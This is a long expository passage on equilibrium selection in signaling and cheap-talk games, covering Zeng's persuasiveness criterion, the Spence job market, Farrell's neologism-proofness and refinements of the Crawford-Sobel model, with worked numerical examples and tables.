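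The two-type job market has the last property because no worker would get more than 2 units of education to raise their wage from 1 to 2. Cho and Sobel used similar assumptions to show that D1 selects the Riley outcome, so the two tests can give different results in the same game.

Zeng ranks equilibria by comparing payoffs type by type, starting with the highest type. Equilibrium A ranks above equilibrium B if some type j gets more in A than in B and every type above j gets the same in both. The top-ranked equilibrium produces the lexicographically maximum outcome. It is the best equilibrium for the highest type and, if several are equally good for that type, the best of those for the next highest type, and so on.

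An equilibrium is most persuasive if it is more persuasive than every other equilibrium that gives the types different payoffs. For equilibria in which nobody randomises, Zeng proves three theorems:

1. The lexicographically maximum equilibrium is most persuasive.
2. Any other most persuasive equilibrium gives every type the same payoff as this one.
3. The most persuasive outcome is unique, except for a negligible set of priors.

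The third theorem also assumes that, with the receiver's belief held fixed, each type's payoff has a single peak as the message becomes costlier. Without this assumption, two equilibria could give everyone the same payoffs through different messages.

### What the ablest workers prefer

With two types, the equilibrium that high workers prefer is selected, which is the pool at zero education when p is below one half and the Riley outcome when p is above it. At exactly one half, high workers are indifferent, and the pool is selected because low workers prefer it, since it pays them 1.5 instead of 1.

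With three types there are four outcomes to compare. Higher types never choose less education than lower ones in equilibrium, so workers who share a level must have adjacent abilities, and there are only four ways to divide three abilities into such groups. Within each division, high workers prefer the equilibrium with the least education. Each of the four can win, depending on the workforce:

| Share of abilities 1, 2 and 3 | Lexicographically maximum outcome | Payoffs |
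|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 60 per cent | Nobody gets education | 2.4, 2.4, 2.4 |
| 35, 20, 45 per cent | Abilities 2 and 3 share level 1.69 | 1, 1.85, 2.13 |
| 35, 60, 5 per cent | Only ability 3 gets education, at 2.74 | 1.63, 1.63, 2.09 |
| 60, 30, 10 per cent | Riley outcome, with levels 0, 1 and 3 | 1, 1.5, 2 |

D1 selects the Riley outcome in every row. High workers would get 2 from that outcome whatever the mix of workers, so it beats the alternatives only if they can't get more than 2 by sharing an education level with other workers or by letting the others share one.

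The lexicographically maximum outcome depends on the share of each type, so a very rare type no longer has a large effect. In the Riley outcome, one worker in a million with ability one half lowered everyone else's payoff. In the lexicographically maximum outcome with p = 0.8, that worker joins those of ability 1 at zero education, where the wage falls by less than a millionth. Workers of ability 2 still get almost exactly 1.5.

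However, near the point where two outcomes tie, a small change in the workforce can greatly affect the lower types. At p = 0.51, the pool would pay everyone 1.49. Compared with the pool, the Riley outcome leaves each high worker 0.01 better off and each low worker 0.49 worse off. The prediction also assumes that firms and workers agree on the value of p, which D1 does not require.

### Why nobody refuses to follow

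Zeng proves the first theorem by contradiction. Let the lexicographically maximum equilibrium challenge some other equilibrium. Take the highest type that does better in the challenger, together with all the types that send the same message as this type in that equilibrium. By single crossing, the willing types in this group are the higher ones and the reluctant types are the lower ones. Let the reluctant types leave in order of ability, highest first.

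Now suppose that some type j refuses, because it gets more by staying than it would in the challenger even after the higher types have left. Zeng shows that a smaller market with only type j and the types below it has an equilibrium in which j gets at least what it got by staying.

The higher types can then return to the market. A result of Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite implies that the full market has an equilibrium in which the types up to j do at least as well as in the smaller market, and every higher type does at least as well as in the challenger. This equilibrium would rank above the challenger, but the challenger was supposed to rank highest, so no type refuses.

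For the workforce in the third row of the table, the challenger failed because it wasn't the best equilibrium for the high workers, and the middle workers' refusal points to a better one. In the challenger, middle and high workers shared education 1.08, but the middle workers refused to follow because staying paid them 1.63. In a market with only low and middle workers, pooling at zero education is an equilibrium and pays the middle workers that same 1.63. High workers can be added at education 2.74, where they get 2.09 instead of the challenger's 1.72.

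High workers do well in the new equilibrium partly because middle workers do. A middle worker gets 1.63, compared with 1.5 in the Riley outcome, and so is less tempted to imitate a high worker. High workers therefore need 2.74 units of education to separate, instead of 3.

For the second theorem, suppose that another equilibrium challenges the lexicographically maximum one. Some type must gain from the switch, and in the challenger it must share its message with higher types, because otherwise one could again build an equilibrium that ranks above the top one. At least one of those higher types must lose from the switch. That type currently sends a costlier message, and when lower types abandon that message, the receiver thinks better of those who still send it. The higher type therefore has no reason to follow, whatever order the types leave in. This is why the high workers at education 1.69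 stayed there when the middle workers switched to the pool.

### When schools offer only two levels

Cho and Sobel constructed a game to show that their result on D1 needs a continuous range of messages. Workers have ability 2/3 or 1 with equal probability, and schools offer only education 0 or 1. Education 1 costs the low type 1/2 and the high type 1/4. The game has three equilibria:

| | Wage without education | Payoff of low type | Payoff of high type |
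|---|---|---|---|
| High type gets education | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Two thirds of high workers get education | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Nobody gets education | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

All three pass D1. In the first two, workers already use both levels, so no message is unexpected. In the third, education 1 is unexpected, but even a firm certain of high ability would pay only 1, leaving a high worker with 3/4.

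Zeng's theorems don't cover this game, because the messages are not continuous and one equilibrium involves randomising, but the equilibria are easy to compare directly. Both types do best when nobody gets education, so if firms believe that both types choose zero education, both want to choose it. The equilibrium with no education is therefore more persuasive than the other two, and neither of them can challenge it, since no type would gain.

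The second equilibrium is the tipping point between the other two. If more than a third of high workers skip education, the wage without it rises above 3/4, and the rest gain by skipping it too.

### Insurance and the order of moves

In insurance markets, customers know their own risk and companies don't. In some models customers propose contracts, which makes the contract a signal, and in others companies make the first offer. The intuitive criterion selects the Riley outcome when customers move first, while Wilson's test, which lets rivals withdraw contracts, can select a pooling outcome when companies do. Martin Hellwig asked in 1987 why the order of moves should matter so much when the arguments used to select an equilibrium look so similar.

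Zeng attributes the difference to the intuitive criterion. Wilson's outcome is also the lexicographically maximum one, so persuasiveness predicts the same outcome when customers move first as Wilson's test predicts when companies move first.

The match requires that a company can't cover a loss on one contract with profit from another, because a customer who proposes a single contract can't arrange such a subsidy. In the two-type job market this restriction is harmless. If a firm pays low workers more than they produce and takes the money from high workers' wages, low workers have less reason to imitate high workers, who then need less education to separate. With p = 0.6, an extra 0.1 for each low worker costs each high worker 0.15 in wages and saves only 0.125 in education costs. With p = 0.4, the same subsidy costs each high worker 0.067 and saves 0.083, so high workers want to increase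 it until nobody gets any education and the market is back at the pool.

How much the match supports persuasiveness depends on one's view of Wilson's test. Riley's version, in which rivals respond by adding contracts, selects the separating outcome when companies move first. Someone who prefers that version could therefore resolve Hellwig's puzzle just as well by keeping the intuitive criterion.

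### A market that learns

A learning model offers a more independent check, because it doesn't assume that anyone reasons about deviations. *Learning to Signal in Markets* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 1994) studies a large market with high-quality and low-quality sellers. Buyers and sellers see what happens at the signals in use, revise their expectations and respond optimally. Now and then, one of them is replaced by a newcomer who may hold different expectations about unused signals, and this occasionally moves the market to another equilibrium. The paper examines where the market spends its time when replacements are very rare.

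If high-quality sellers do better in the Riley outcome than in any other equilibrium, the market settles there, as persuasiveness predicts. If they do better in a pooling equilibrium, the market settles on it only under very strict conditions. When those conditions fail, the market keeps moving between equilibria and may pass through outcomes that aren't equilibria.

The job market with p = 0.1 shows why a pool rarely lasts. If a new firm offers a wage of 2 for education 0.15, the high workers leave zero education to take it and the low workers then follow, as in the Stiglitz critique. With no one left at zero education, another new firm may come to believe that workers without education are average and offer them 1.9, in which case everyone returns.

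According to Zeng, *A Dynamic Model of Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Markets* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 1997) supports persuasiveness because the lexicographically maximum outcome always belongs to the set of outcomes that the market keeps returning to, while the Riley outcome may not. But belonging to this set is much weaker than being its only member. In a working-paper version, Nöldeke and Samuelson (1996) state that the model selects a pool only if it is undefeated and passes D1. The pool at zero education fails D1 for every p, as long as schools offer a suitable level of education. So the model supports persuasiveness firmly when persuasiveness selects the Riley outcome, but only partly when persuasiveness selects a pool.

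The two approaches also differ over signals already in use. In the learning model, newcomers can be wrong only about signals that nobody sends. If schools offer only two levels and high workers choose education 1, both signals are in use, and newcomers learn the wage each one earns. This equilibrium is therefore stable in the learning model, even though both types would prefer the pool. Nöldeke and Samuelson note that when the pool uses a signal that low-quality sellers also send in the Riley outcome, the model may select both the pool and the Riley outcome, or only the Riley outcome.

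### Two equilibria that beat each other

Zeng's theorems don't extend to games without a common ranking of types, although persuasiveness often selects a single outcome there too. In the beer-quiche game, for example, it selects the beer equilibrium, because the wimps follow the surly senders from quiche to beer. The wimps would like to go back to quiche, but the surly senders keep their payoff of 3 by staying with beer.

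Unraveling does not select a single equilibrium in a coordination game that Grossman and Perry credit to Kreps. The sender is one of two equally likely types. Opting out ends the game and gives both players 0.1. If the sender opts in, the receiver must guess the type, and both players get 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one.

| Who opts in | Payoff of type 1 | Payoff of type 2 |
|---|---|---|
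| Type 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Type 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two types can't both opt in, since the receiver could not tell them apart and at least one of them would expect less than 0.1. Suppose only type 2 opts in. If the receiver reads opting in as a sign of type 1, type 1 gains by opting in, and no reluctant type has to follow. The equilibrium in which only type 1 opts in is therefore more persuasive than the one in which only type 2 does. By the same argument, the reverse is also true, and both are more persuasive than the equilibrium in which nobody opts in. Both therefore meet the definition of most persuasive, and the receiver has two equally good readings of opting in.

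Zeng thinks it more reasonable to expect that nobody opts in. The players have no way to settle on one of the two readings, so the receiver guesses at random, and a sender who opts in gets 0 on average. Zeng calls an equilibrium least persuasive if every equilibrium with different payoffs is more persuasive, and suggests that the least persuasive equilibrium may be the safe prediction in such cases.

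### Three equilibria in a cycle

Zeng's other example, which comes from Mailath and colleagues, has three equally likely types and four messages. One message ends the game and gives both players 2. Each of the other messages, A, B and C, suits two of the types, who can send it together:

| Equilibrium | Payoff of type 1 | Payoff of type 2 | Payoff of type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types 1 and 3 send A | 5 | 2 | 4 |
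| Types 1 and 2 send B | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Types 2 and 3 send C | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Everyone opts out | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The C equilibrium is more persuasive than the A equilibrium, because type 2 would get 4 instead of 2 by sending C, and type 3 would get 5 instead of 4. The B equilibrium is more persuasive than the C equilibrium, because types 1 and 2 both gain, and the A equilibrium is more persuasive than the B equilibrium, because types 1 and 3 both gain. None of these comparisons holds in reverse. For example, type 1 would leave the C equilibrium for A, but type 3 would stay, because it gets 5 from C and only 4 from A.

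So no equilibrium is most persuasive. Older tests don't help either, since all four equilibria pass D1 and none of them is undefeated.

The cycle matters because each pair of types needs to stay together. After message A, the receiver can accommodate or exploit the sender. Accommodating produces the payoffs in the table and gives the receiver 4 from type 1 and 5 from type 3. Exploiting gives the receiver 6 from type 1 and nothing from type 3, and leaves type 1 with −2. If types 1 and 3 are equally likely to have sent A, the receiver expects 4.5 from accommodating and 3 from exploiting. But if it is more than 71 per cent sure that the sender is type 1, it prefers to exploit.

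The receiver has some reason to be that sure. Type 3's favourite equilibrium is the one with message C, and only type 1 gets its highest payoff from A. Types 2 and 3 have the same problem with messages B and C. Zeng calls this a reasonable doubt about who sent the message, and again considers the least persuasive equilibrium, in which everyone opts out, the most reasonable prediction.

### Is the least persuasive equilibrium safe?

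In both examples, opting out protects the sender from a receiver who reads the message differently, but it also lowers payoffs. In the three-type game, the sender and the receiver each get 2 when the sender opts out, while they would each average 3.67 in any of the other equilibria. Strangers who play once may end up with this outcome. If they play repeatedly and happen to start with one of the better equilibria, they have a shared record of what each message means, so the sender has less reason to doubt how the receiver will read it.

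The beliefs that support opting out are not especially robust either. In the coordination game, the receiver must think that the two types are exactly equally likely to opt in. If it thought one type was 51 per cent likely, it would always guess that type, and that type would then opt in. A large population of receivers could avoid this problem by splitting their guesses, but between 45 and 55 per cent of them would have to guess each type. In the three-type game, a receiver who saw message A and kept the prior would expect 3 from accommodating and 2 from exploiting, so it would accommodate, and types 1 and 3 would deviate.

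A small change in payoffs can also reverse the prediction. If type 3 got 5.01 in the A equilibrium instead of 4, it would no longer leave for C. The A equilibrium would then beat all the others and be the unique most persuasive one. At 4.99 the cycle remains, and Zeng suggests that everyone opts out, which is the least persuasive outcome.

Some games of this kind also have no least persuasive equilibrium. Suppose that opting out of the coordination game gives each player −0.1 instead of 0.1. The equilibrium in which nobody opts in disappears, because a random guess is now better than opting out. There are now equilibria in which both types opt in and the receiver guesses type 1 with any probability from 45 to 55 per cent. None of these is more persuasive than another, because if type 1 prefers a new probability, type 2 prefers the old one. Once the receiver thinks that type 1 has left, type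 2 can expect a correct guess by staying. The equilibria in which only one type opts in still beat each other and all of these, so no equilibrium is beaten by all the rest.

The least persuasive equilibrium can be a poor prediction. In the game with two education levels, it has high-type workers going to school and gives both types their lowest payoffs, and it is the equilibrium that the persuasiveness criterion was meant to rule out. The suggestion to select the least persuasive equilibrium therefore applies only when persuasiveness does not select a unique equilibrium, and Zeng leaves open whether it holds beyond the two examples.

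## Can equilibria unravel when talk is free?

Cheap talk is neither costly like schooling nor verifiable like a certificate, so an unexpected message can upset an equilibrium only through what its words mean.

Tests on off-path beliefs do not rule out any equilibrium outcomes when talk is free. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores whatever the sender says. Suppose there are two types of sender. If both always stay silent, "I am type 1" is an off-path message, and a test could restrict what the receiver believes after it. But the outcome is the same if both types toss a coin and say either "I am type 1" or "I am type 2". Both messages are then on-path, by Bayes' rule neither is informative, and no off-path beliefs remain to restrict. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, point out that any cheap-talk equilibrium outcome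 can arise with every message in use, so the intuitive criterion and D1 reject none of them. Workers who signal through education could not randomize over all education levels in the same way, because the levels differ in cost.

### Claims that are true if believed

Farrell's solution, in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), was to assume that the players already share a language. They always have some unused sentence available, and the receiver understands its literal meaning even if nobody expected to hear it, so she only has to decide whether to believe it. Farrell called such a sentence a neologism.

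As in Grossman and Perry's test, let u\*(t) be type t's equilibrium payoff and a(K) the receiver's best response if it believes that the type is in the set K. The claim "my type is in K" is self-signalling if

- u(t, a(K)) > u\*(t) for every type t in K, and
- u(t, a(K)) ≤ u\*(t) for every type t outside K.

If the receiver believes such a claim, exactly the types in K want to make it, so the belief is correct. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no claim is self-signalling relative to it. Grossman and Perry's conditions are almost the same, but their test requires an off-path message, whereas Farrell assumes that senders can always say something new. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap‐talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) tested the idea in the laboratory.

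### Three games with two types

Farrell illustrated the test with three games, which Zeng calls "I Will Tell You", "I Won't Tell You" and "I Can't Tell You". The receiver has one action suited to type 1, one suited to type 2, and a compromise that is best under the prior. Each cell lists type 1's payoff, then type 2's.

| Receiver's action | I Will Tell You | I Won't Tell You | I Can't Tell You |
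|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to type 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Suited to type 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Compromise | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |

In "I Will Tell You", each type wants the receiver to identify it. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar situation, in which an employer must offer a worker either a demanding or an undemanding job. Both types get 3 in the equilibrium where they tell the truth and 2 in the babbling equilibrium. Relative to babbling, "I am type 1" is self-signalling, because if believed, it would give type 1 a payoff of 3 instead of 2 and type 2 a payoff of 0. Babbling therefore fails Farrell's test, while the truthful equilibrium passes because neither type can get more than 3.

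In the game "I Won't Tell You", truth-telling is again an equilibrium, but it gives each type a payoff of only 1. Either type would gain by saying "I would rather not tell you which type I am". If the receiver believed that both types would say this, she would compromise, and both would get 2. The truthful equilibrium therefore fails the test, while the babbling equilibrium passes it.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives a political example with the same structure. A centrist incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for voters, and can prove it or stay silent. The two cases are equally likely. A voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from the incumbent, so a voter who learns nothing from silence re-elects the incumbent. But there are also equilibria in which the voter takes silence as a sign that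 one particular challenger is better, and the incumbent always loses. An incumbent who said "I would keep quiet in either case, so don't read anything into it" would gain in both cases if believed, and the statement would be true.

In the game "I Can't Tell You", the only equilibrium fails the test. Type 1 wants the receiver to know its type. Type 2 most wants a compromise, but would rather pass for type 1 than be identified. The types can't separate, because type 2 would imitate type 1 and get 1 instead of 0. Babbling is therefore the only equilibrium. Relative to babbling, the claim "I am type 1" is self-signalling, since if believed it would raise type 1's payoff from 0 to 2 and lower type 2's from 2 to 1.

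Type 2 keeps quiet because it expects a payoff of 2 from silence. But once type 1 speaks up, a silent sender must be type 2.

| Who says "I am type 1" | Payoff of type 1 | Payoff of type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2 |
| Type 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both types | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, type 2 can also get a payoff of 1 by making the claim, so it does. Since both types now make the claim, the receiver learns nothing from it and compromises, and both payoffs return to their original values. Type 1 could try a stronger sentence, such as "I really am type 1", but type 2 would soon say that too. This is the Stiglitz critique in a cheap-talk setting, and Zeng credits the point to Rabin.

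### A sender who exaggerates

The difficulty extends beyond small examples to Crawford and Sobel's model, where the sender's type t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the receiver wants an action equal to t. The sender wants the action to be t + b, where b is the bias. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action that player wants. For example, if b = 0.1, an expert who knows that a project needs a budget of 0.4 wants it to get 0.5.

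Full revelation is impossible, because a sender whom the receiver took literally would add 0.1 to every report. Vague reports can still be credible. Suppose types below a cutoff x send a low message and types above it send a high one. The receiver answers with the average type in each group, x/2 and (1 + x)/2. The type at the cutoff must be indifferent, so its preferred action has to lie halfway between the two answers:

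x + 0.1 = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 0.3.

The receiver chooses 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one. The high group is much wider than the low group, so the high message is vague enough that types just below 0.3 don't want to send it. An equilibrium with N distinct answers exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.1, this allows at most two answers, so the only other equilibrium outcome is babbling, in which the receiver always chooses 0.5.

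Economists usually assume that players use the most informative equilibrium, which both players prefer before the sender learns its type. The receiver's average loss is 0.031 with two messages and 0.083 with babbling, and the sender's is 0.01 higher in each case. After learning its type, however, the sender prefers babbling if its type is between 0.225 and 0.475. Under babbling, type 0.4 gets exactly the action it wants. Chen and colleagues therefore do not find the average payoffs a compelling reason to select the most informative equilibrium.

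Farrell's test rejects babbling, where the receiver chooses 0.5. If a sender says "my type is below 0.2" and the receiver believes it, the receiver chooses 0.1 instead. A sender of type 0.2 is indifferent between these two actions because she wants 0.3, which is halfway between them. All lower types therefore gain by making the claim, and all higher types would lose.

But the two-message equilibrium fails as well. Let a sender claim "my type is above y". The receiver would answer (1 + y)/2, and type y must be indifferent between this and the 0.65 it gets from the high message. Its preferred action is therefore halfway between them:

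y + 0.1 = (0.65 + (1 + y)/2)/2, which gives y = 0.633.

The receiver answers this claim with 0.817. Only types above 0.633 prefer 0.817 to 0.65, so the claim is self-signalling and no equilibrium passes the test. Chen and colleagues report that, in this uniform, quadratic version of the model, the same happens for every bias that allows more than one equilibrium outcome.

### Where the claims lead

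The two claims have different consequences once other senders respond. When types below 0.2 leave babbling, the senders who remain have an average type of 0.6. Type 0.22 now prefers 0.1 to 0.6, so it makes the claim too. If all senders and the receiver keep adjusting to each other, the cutoff moves from 0.2 to 0.25, then to 0.275, and approaches 0.3. The claim ends up meaning "below 0.3", which is less informative than its original meaning but still informative. This unraveling leads from babbling to the two-message equilibrium.

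We start in the two-message equilibrium and let types above 0.633 make their claim. The table shows which types use each message, with the receiver's answer in brackets.

| Round | Low message | High message | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 0.30 (0.15) | 0.30 to 0.63 (0.47) | 0.63 to 1 (0.82) |
| Second | 0 to 0.21 (0.10) | 0.21 to 0.54 (0.38) | 0.54 to 1 (0.77) |
| Third | 0 to 0.14 (0.07) | 0.14 to 0.47 (0.31) | 0.47 to 1 (0.74) |
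| Sixth | 0 to 0.02 (0.01) | 0.02 to 0.35 (0.19) | 0.35 to 1 (0.68) |
| Eventually | nobody | 0 to 0.30 (0.15) | 0.30 to 1 (0.65) |

When the best senders leave the high message for the new claim, the receiver's action after the high message falls from 0.65 to 0.47, and senders between 0.54 and 0.63 switch too. Their move lowers the action after the new claim and lowers the action after the high message further, which draws senders from the low message to the high one. In the end, nobody uses the low message. The old high message now gets the low message's former action, and the new claim gets the high message's, so every type gets the same action as before but sends a different message.

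*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) proves that such sequences of best responses lead to the most informative outcome from any starting point, provided that there are enough messages, the players use them in a shared order, and a regularity condition holds, which this example satisfies. So Farrell's test correctly shows that some senders in the two-message equilibrium have a reason to send a new message, but their gain does not last.

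### Richer announcements and further questions

Economists have tried to repair neologism-proofness by changing which claims count as credible. *Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1991) allows deviating types to send different messages as part of one plan. Suppose each of two types gets 3 if the receiver identifies it, 2 if the receiver mistakes it for the other, and 1 if the receiver remains unsure, as under babbling. Babbling passes Farrell's test because "I am type 1" would attract type 2 as well. But a sender can announce, "I would tell you my type whichever it was, and I am type 1." Each type prefers 3 to 2, so each would state its type truthfully, and the announcement breaks the babbling equilibrium.

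Announcement-proofness therefore rejects some equilibria that Farrell's test wrongly accepts. It doesn't restore the ones his test wrongly rejects, because a single claim is also an announcement. Chen and colleagues report that announcement-proofness also eliminates every equilibrium in the uniform, quadratic model whenever there is more than one outcome.

Rabin (1990), in *Communication between Rational Agents*, sets a higher standard for belief. Roughly, the receiver must believe a claim only if it gives every type making it that type's best possible outcome, and if the receiver's response would stay the same when other types who might be tempted also made the claim. "I am type 1" meets this standard in "I Will Tell You" but not in "I Can't Tell You", where type 2 might be tempted to say it too. In the model with a bias of 0.1, a sender who honestly reports its exact type gets an action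 that is 0.1 too low, and a vague claim gives at most one type its preferred action, so Rabin's criterion rejects no equilibrium, not even babbling.

The receiver may also ask a follow-up question. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2006) considers three equally likely types, a, b and c, who each get 1 when they pool. If the receiver believed the claim "I am a or b", types a and b would get 2 and type c would get −1, so the claim is self-signalling. But a receiver who believes it will want to know which of the two is speaking. Types a and b would gladly answer, since each gets 4 when the receiver identifies it. Type c can foresee this, make the same claim, and then pass for type a, which gives it 3. The original claim is therefore not credible, and the pooling equilibrium does not unravel.

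The receiver would be better off if it could promise not to ask a follow-up question. In one equilibrium, types a and b pool and type c separates, which gives the receiver 3.67 on average instead of 3, but the follow-up question eliminates this equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström also give an example in which further questions improve communication by breaking up a pool or discrediting an objection to full separation. Their argument assumes that asking again doesn't make the receiver doubt its earlier conclusions.

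Gieczewski and Titova widen the set of deviations further. A group of types may spread over several messages, including messages already in use, as long as only its members are able and willing to join. They study senders whose types all rank the receiver's actions the same way, such as an incumbent who wants to win whatever the state of the world. With these preferences and pure cheap talk, their test selects the sender's best equilibrium. When senders also have evidence, there may be no equilibrium that passes the test without further conditions on the evidence or on preferences.

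### No incentive to separate

Chen and colleagues avoid the existence problem by considering only one claim, that the sender is the lowest type. An equilibrium satisfies their condition, no incentive to separate, if the lowest type does at least as well as it would by credibly revealing itself.

With a bias of 0.1, type 0 wants an action of 0.1. Under babbling it gets 0.5 and would rather reveal itself to get 0, so babbling fails. The two-message equilibrium passes because it gives type 0 an action of 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is. Chen and colleagues prove that some equilibrium always passes in Crawford and Sobel's model, and that only the most informative outcome passes under a monotonicity condition. The condition is roughly that if the first cutoff is higher, all later cutoffs must be higher too. It holds when types are uniform and losses are quadratic.

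The condition singles out the lowest type because senders generally want to seem higher than they are. If the receiver attributes an unexpected message to type 0, senders have little reason to send it. In the two-message equilibrium, the receiver could respond to every unexpected message with an action of 0, and no type would send one. Under babbling, the same response would attract all types below 0.15. Any action other than 0.5 would attract some types, so babbling survives only if the receiver responds the same way to every possible message.

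A small amount of evidence has the same effect as the condition. If senders can prove that their type is no higher than it really is, type 0 can prove that it is type 0. This rules out the babbling equilibrium but not the two-message equilibrium. If senders could instead prove that their type is no lower than it really is, all cheap-talk equilibria would unravel from the top, as with Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers.

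Chen and colleagues also derive the condition from slight changes to the game. In one version, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes every message literally. In the other, lying has a small cost. As these changes shrink to zero, the equilibria approach ones that satisfy the condition, provided that higher types never send lower messages and, in the version with lying costs, that the receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action. These restrictions matter because, in a finite model with honest senders and literal receivers, every cheap-talk equilibrium is the limit of equilibria that violate them.

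The condition does not always select a single outcome. Suppose there are only three equally likely types, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the bias is still 0.1. The condition rules out babbling but allows both full revelation and an equilibrium in which type 0 reveals itself while the other two pool. It also requires an obvious lowest type, so it does not apply to Farrell's games, where neither type has that role.

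### A shared order of words

Gordon and colleagues reach the same outcome by assuming that the players agree on which messages are higher. Higher types never send lower messages, and the receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action. The order also applies to unused messages, so if every type says "low", the receiver must attribute "high" to type 1, the highest type.

With a bias of 0.1 again and two messages, the types that send "low" form an interval starting at 0, so their average is at most 0.5 and a sensible receiver never answers "low" with more than that. Similarly, the answer to "high" is never less than 0.5. Given these limits, types below 0.15 can't do better with "high", and types above 0.65 can't do better with "low". These bounds on the cutoff narrow the range of sensible answers, which narrows the range of sensible cutoffs further.

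| Step | Answer to "low" | Answer to "high" | Cutoff between the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.075 to 0.325 | 0.575 to 0.825 | 0.225 to 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.113 to 0.238 | 0.613 to 0.738 | 0.263 to 0.388 |
| Limit | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.3 |

Each step deletes weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. The first step eliminates babbling. If everybody said "low", types above 0.65 would switch to "high" to get the answer 1, and if everybody said "high", types below 0.15 would switch to "low".

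The argument needs both the order and the deletion. Without the order, "low" could just as well mean that the type is high, and no way of using the words would dominate another. With the order alone, players who want exactly the same thing could still have an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender. When there are more messages than the equilibrium needs, senders use only the highest ones, which Gordon and colleagues interpret as exaggeration. The claim "my type is above 0.633" is then no longer a threat, because it would need a message higher than those already in use.

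How much this explains depends on where the order comes from. An order seems natural for numbers or grades, where both players can tell which report is higher. But the explanation assumes that words keep their order however strong the incentive to exaggerate, and some of the disagreement between the tests was about how words keep their meaning.

Antíc and Persico (2022), in *Equilibrium Selection Through Forward Induction in Cheap Talk Games*, base their argument on an action taken before the talk instead of on the messages. Before the sender learns its type, each player can pay to change its own preferences, and the other player sees the change. Suppose the players expect to babble, which gives the sender an average loss of 0.093, and the sender pays 0.03 to reduce its bias from 0.1 to 0.09. Including the payment, its average loss is then 0.121 if they babble anyway and 0.067 if they use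 the two-message equilibrium. The payment makes sense only if the sender expects the two-message equilibrium, so it works like burning money in Ray's example. For nearly all costs of changing preferences, this reasoning selects the equilibrium that both players prefer on average, if there is one. The ordinary game is the limiting case in which any noticeable change of preferences is prohibitively expensive.

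### What persuasiveness selects

Persuasiveness does not require unused messages or a shared order. Zeng shows that, like Farrell's test, it selects the truthful equilibrium in "I Will Tell You" and babbling in "I Won't Tell You". In "I Can't Tell You" it accepts babbling because no other equilibrium could rule it out. Type 1 would like the receiver to believe its claim, but there is no equilibrium in which only type 1 makes that claim.

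In the Crawford-Sobel model with a bias of 0.1, the two-message equilibrium is more persuasive than babbling. Types below 0.225 prefer the action 0.15 to babbling's 0.5, so they are willing to send the low message. Types between 0.225 and 0.3 prefer 0.5 at first, but they switch to the low message in order, lowest first. Type 0.28, for example, wants 0.38, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.15. Once all lower types have switched, the action for the remaining types is 0.64, and type 0.28 switches too. In the reverse comparison, type 0 would never give up the low message for an action of 0.5.

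With a smaller bias, persuasiveness can fail to select between equilibria. At a bias of 0.03, the most informative equilibrium has four messages, and the types below 0.07 send the lowest. Suppose these types deviate from the three-message equilibrium by sending that message. Type 0.07 wants an action of 0.10. It gets 0.035 if it joins them and about 0.14 if it keeps its original message after they have left. The second is closer to what it wants, so the unraveling stops. The other three messages fail to trigger an unraveling for similar reasons, and the three-message equilibrium cannot unravel the four-message one either. The condition of Chen and colleagues does distinguish between the two equilibria. It rules out the one with three messages, where type 0 gets an action of about 0.11 and would rather reveal itself.

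Zeng acknowledges that persuasiveness does not single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model. He leaves open whether any one criterion can select a unique outcome in both that model and Spence's job market model.

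## Does it help if the sender can explain the deviation in words?

The intuitive criterion relies on a speech that the sender never makes. But job applicants do talk to employers, so some economists have added the speech to the game. The sender then chooses a costly signal, such as a level of education, and also makes a statement, which is free. Unlike in pure cheap talk, the sender can back up the statement with a signal that would be a bad choice for anyone lying.

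### Literal meaning as a default

Adding statements to a game achieves little by itself, because the receiver can ignore them or the words can mean anything. In *Meaningful Talk*, Streb and Torrens (2015) consider a buyer who has to find a seller waiting on the left or the right. Both get 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, the seller says "left" when waiting on the right, and the buyer goes right. This equilibrium survives even if lying slightly lowers the seller's payoff, since a seller who switched to the truth would miss the buyer. Streb and Torrens object that real buyers could not decode such messages, just as they could not call a phone number whose digits the seller had scrambled. In their model of pure talk, the receiver either trusts a statement's literal meaning or ignores the statement.

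Two more recent approaches apply a similar default to costly signals. In one, receivers trust a claim until they meet someone who has lied about it. In the other, they believe a statement unless the sender would have had a reason to lie.

### A population that starts out trusting

In *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, Clark and Fudenberg (2021) study large populations of senders and receivers who meet in random pairs. After each meeting, both people know the sender's type, the signal, the statement and the receiver's action. People eventually leave, and newcomers replace them. A receiver learns the sender's type whatever action she takes, so she chooses what seems best in the current meeting. Senders learn how receivers respond to a signal and statement only by trying them, so inexperienced senders experiment. Clark and Fudenberg ask which patterns of behaviour can last when people live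 long and senders are patient.

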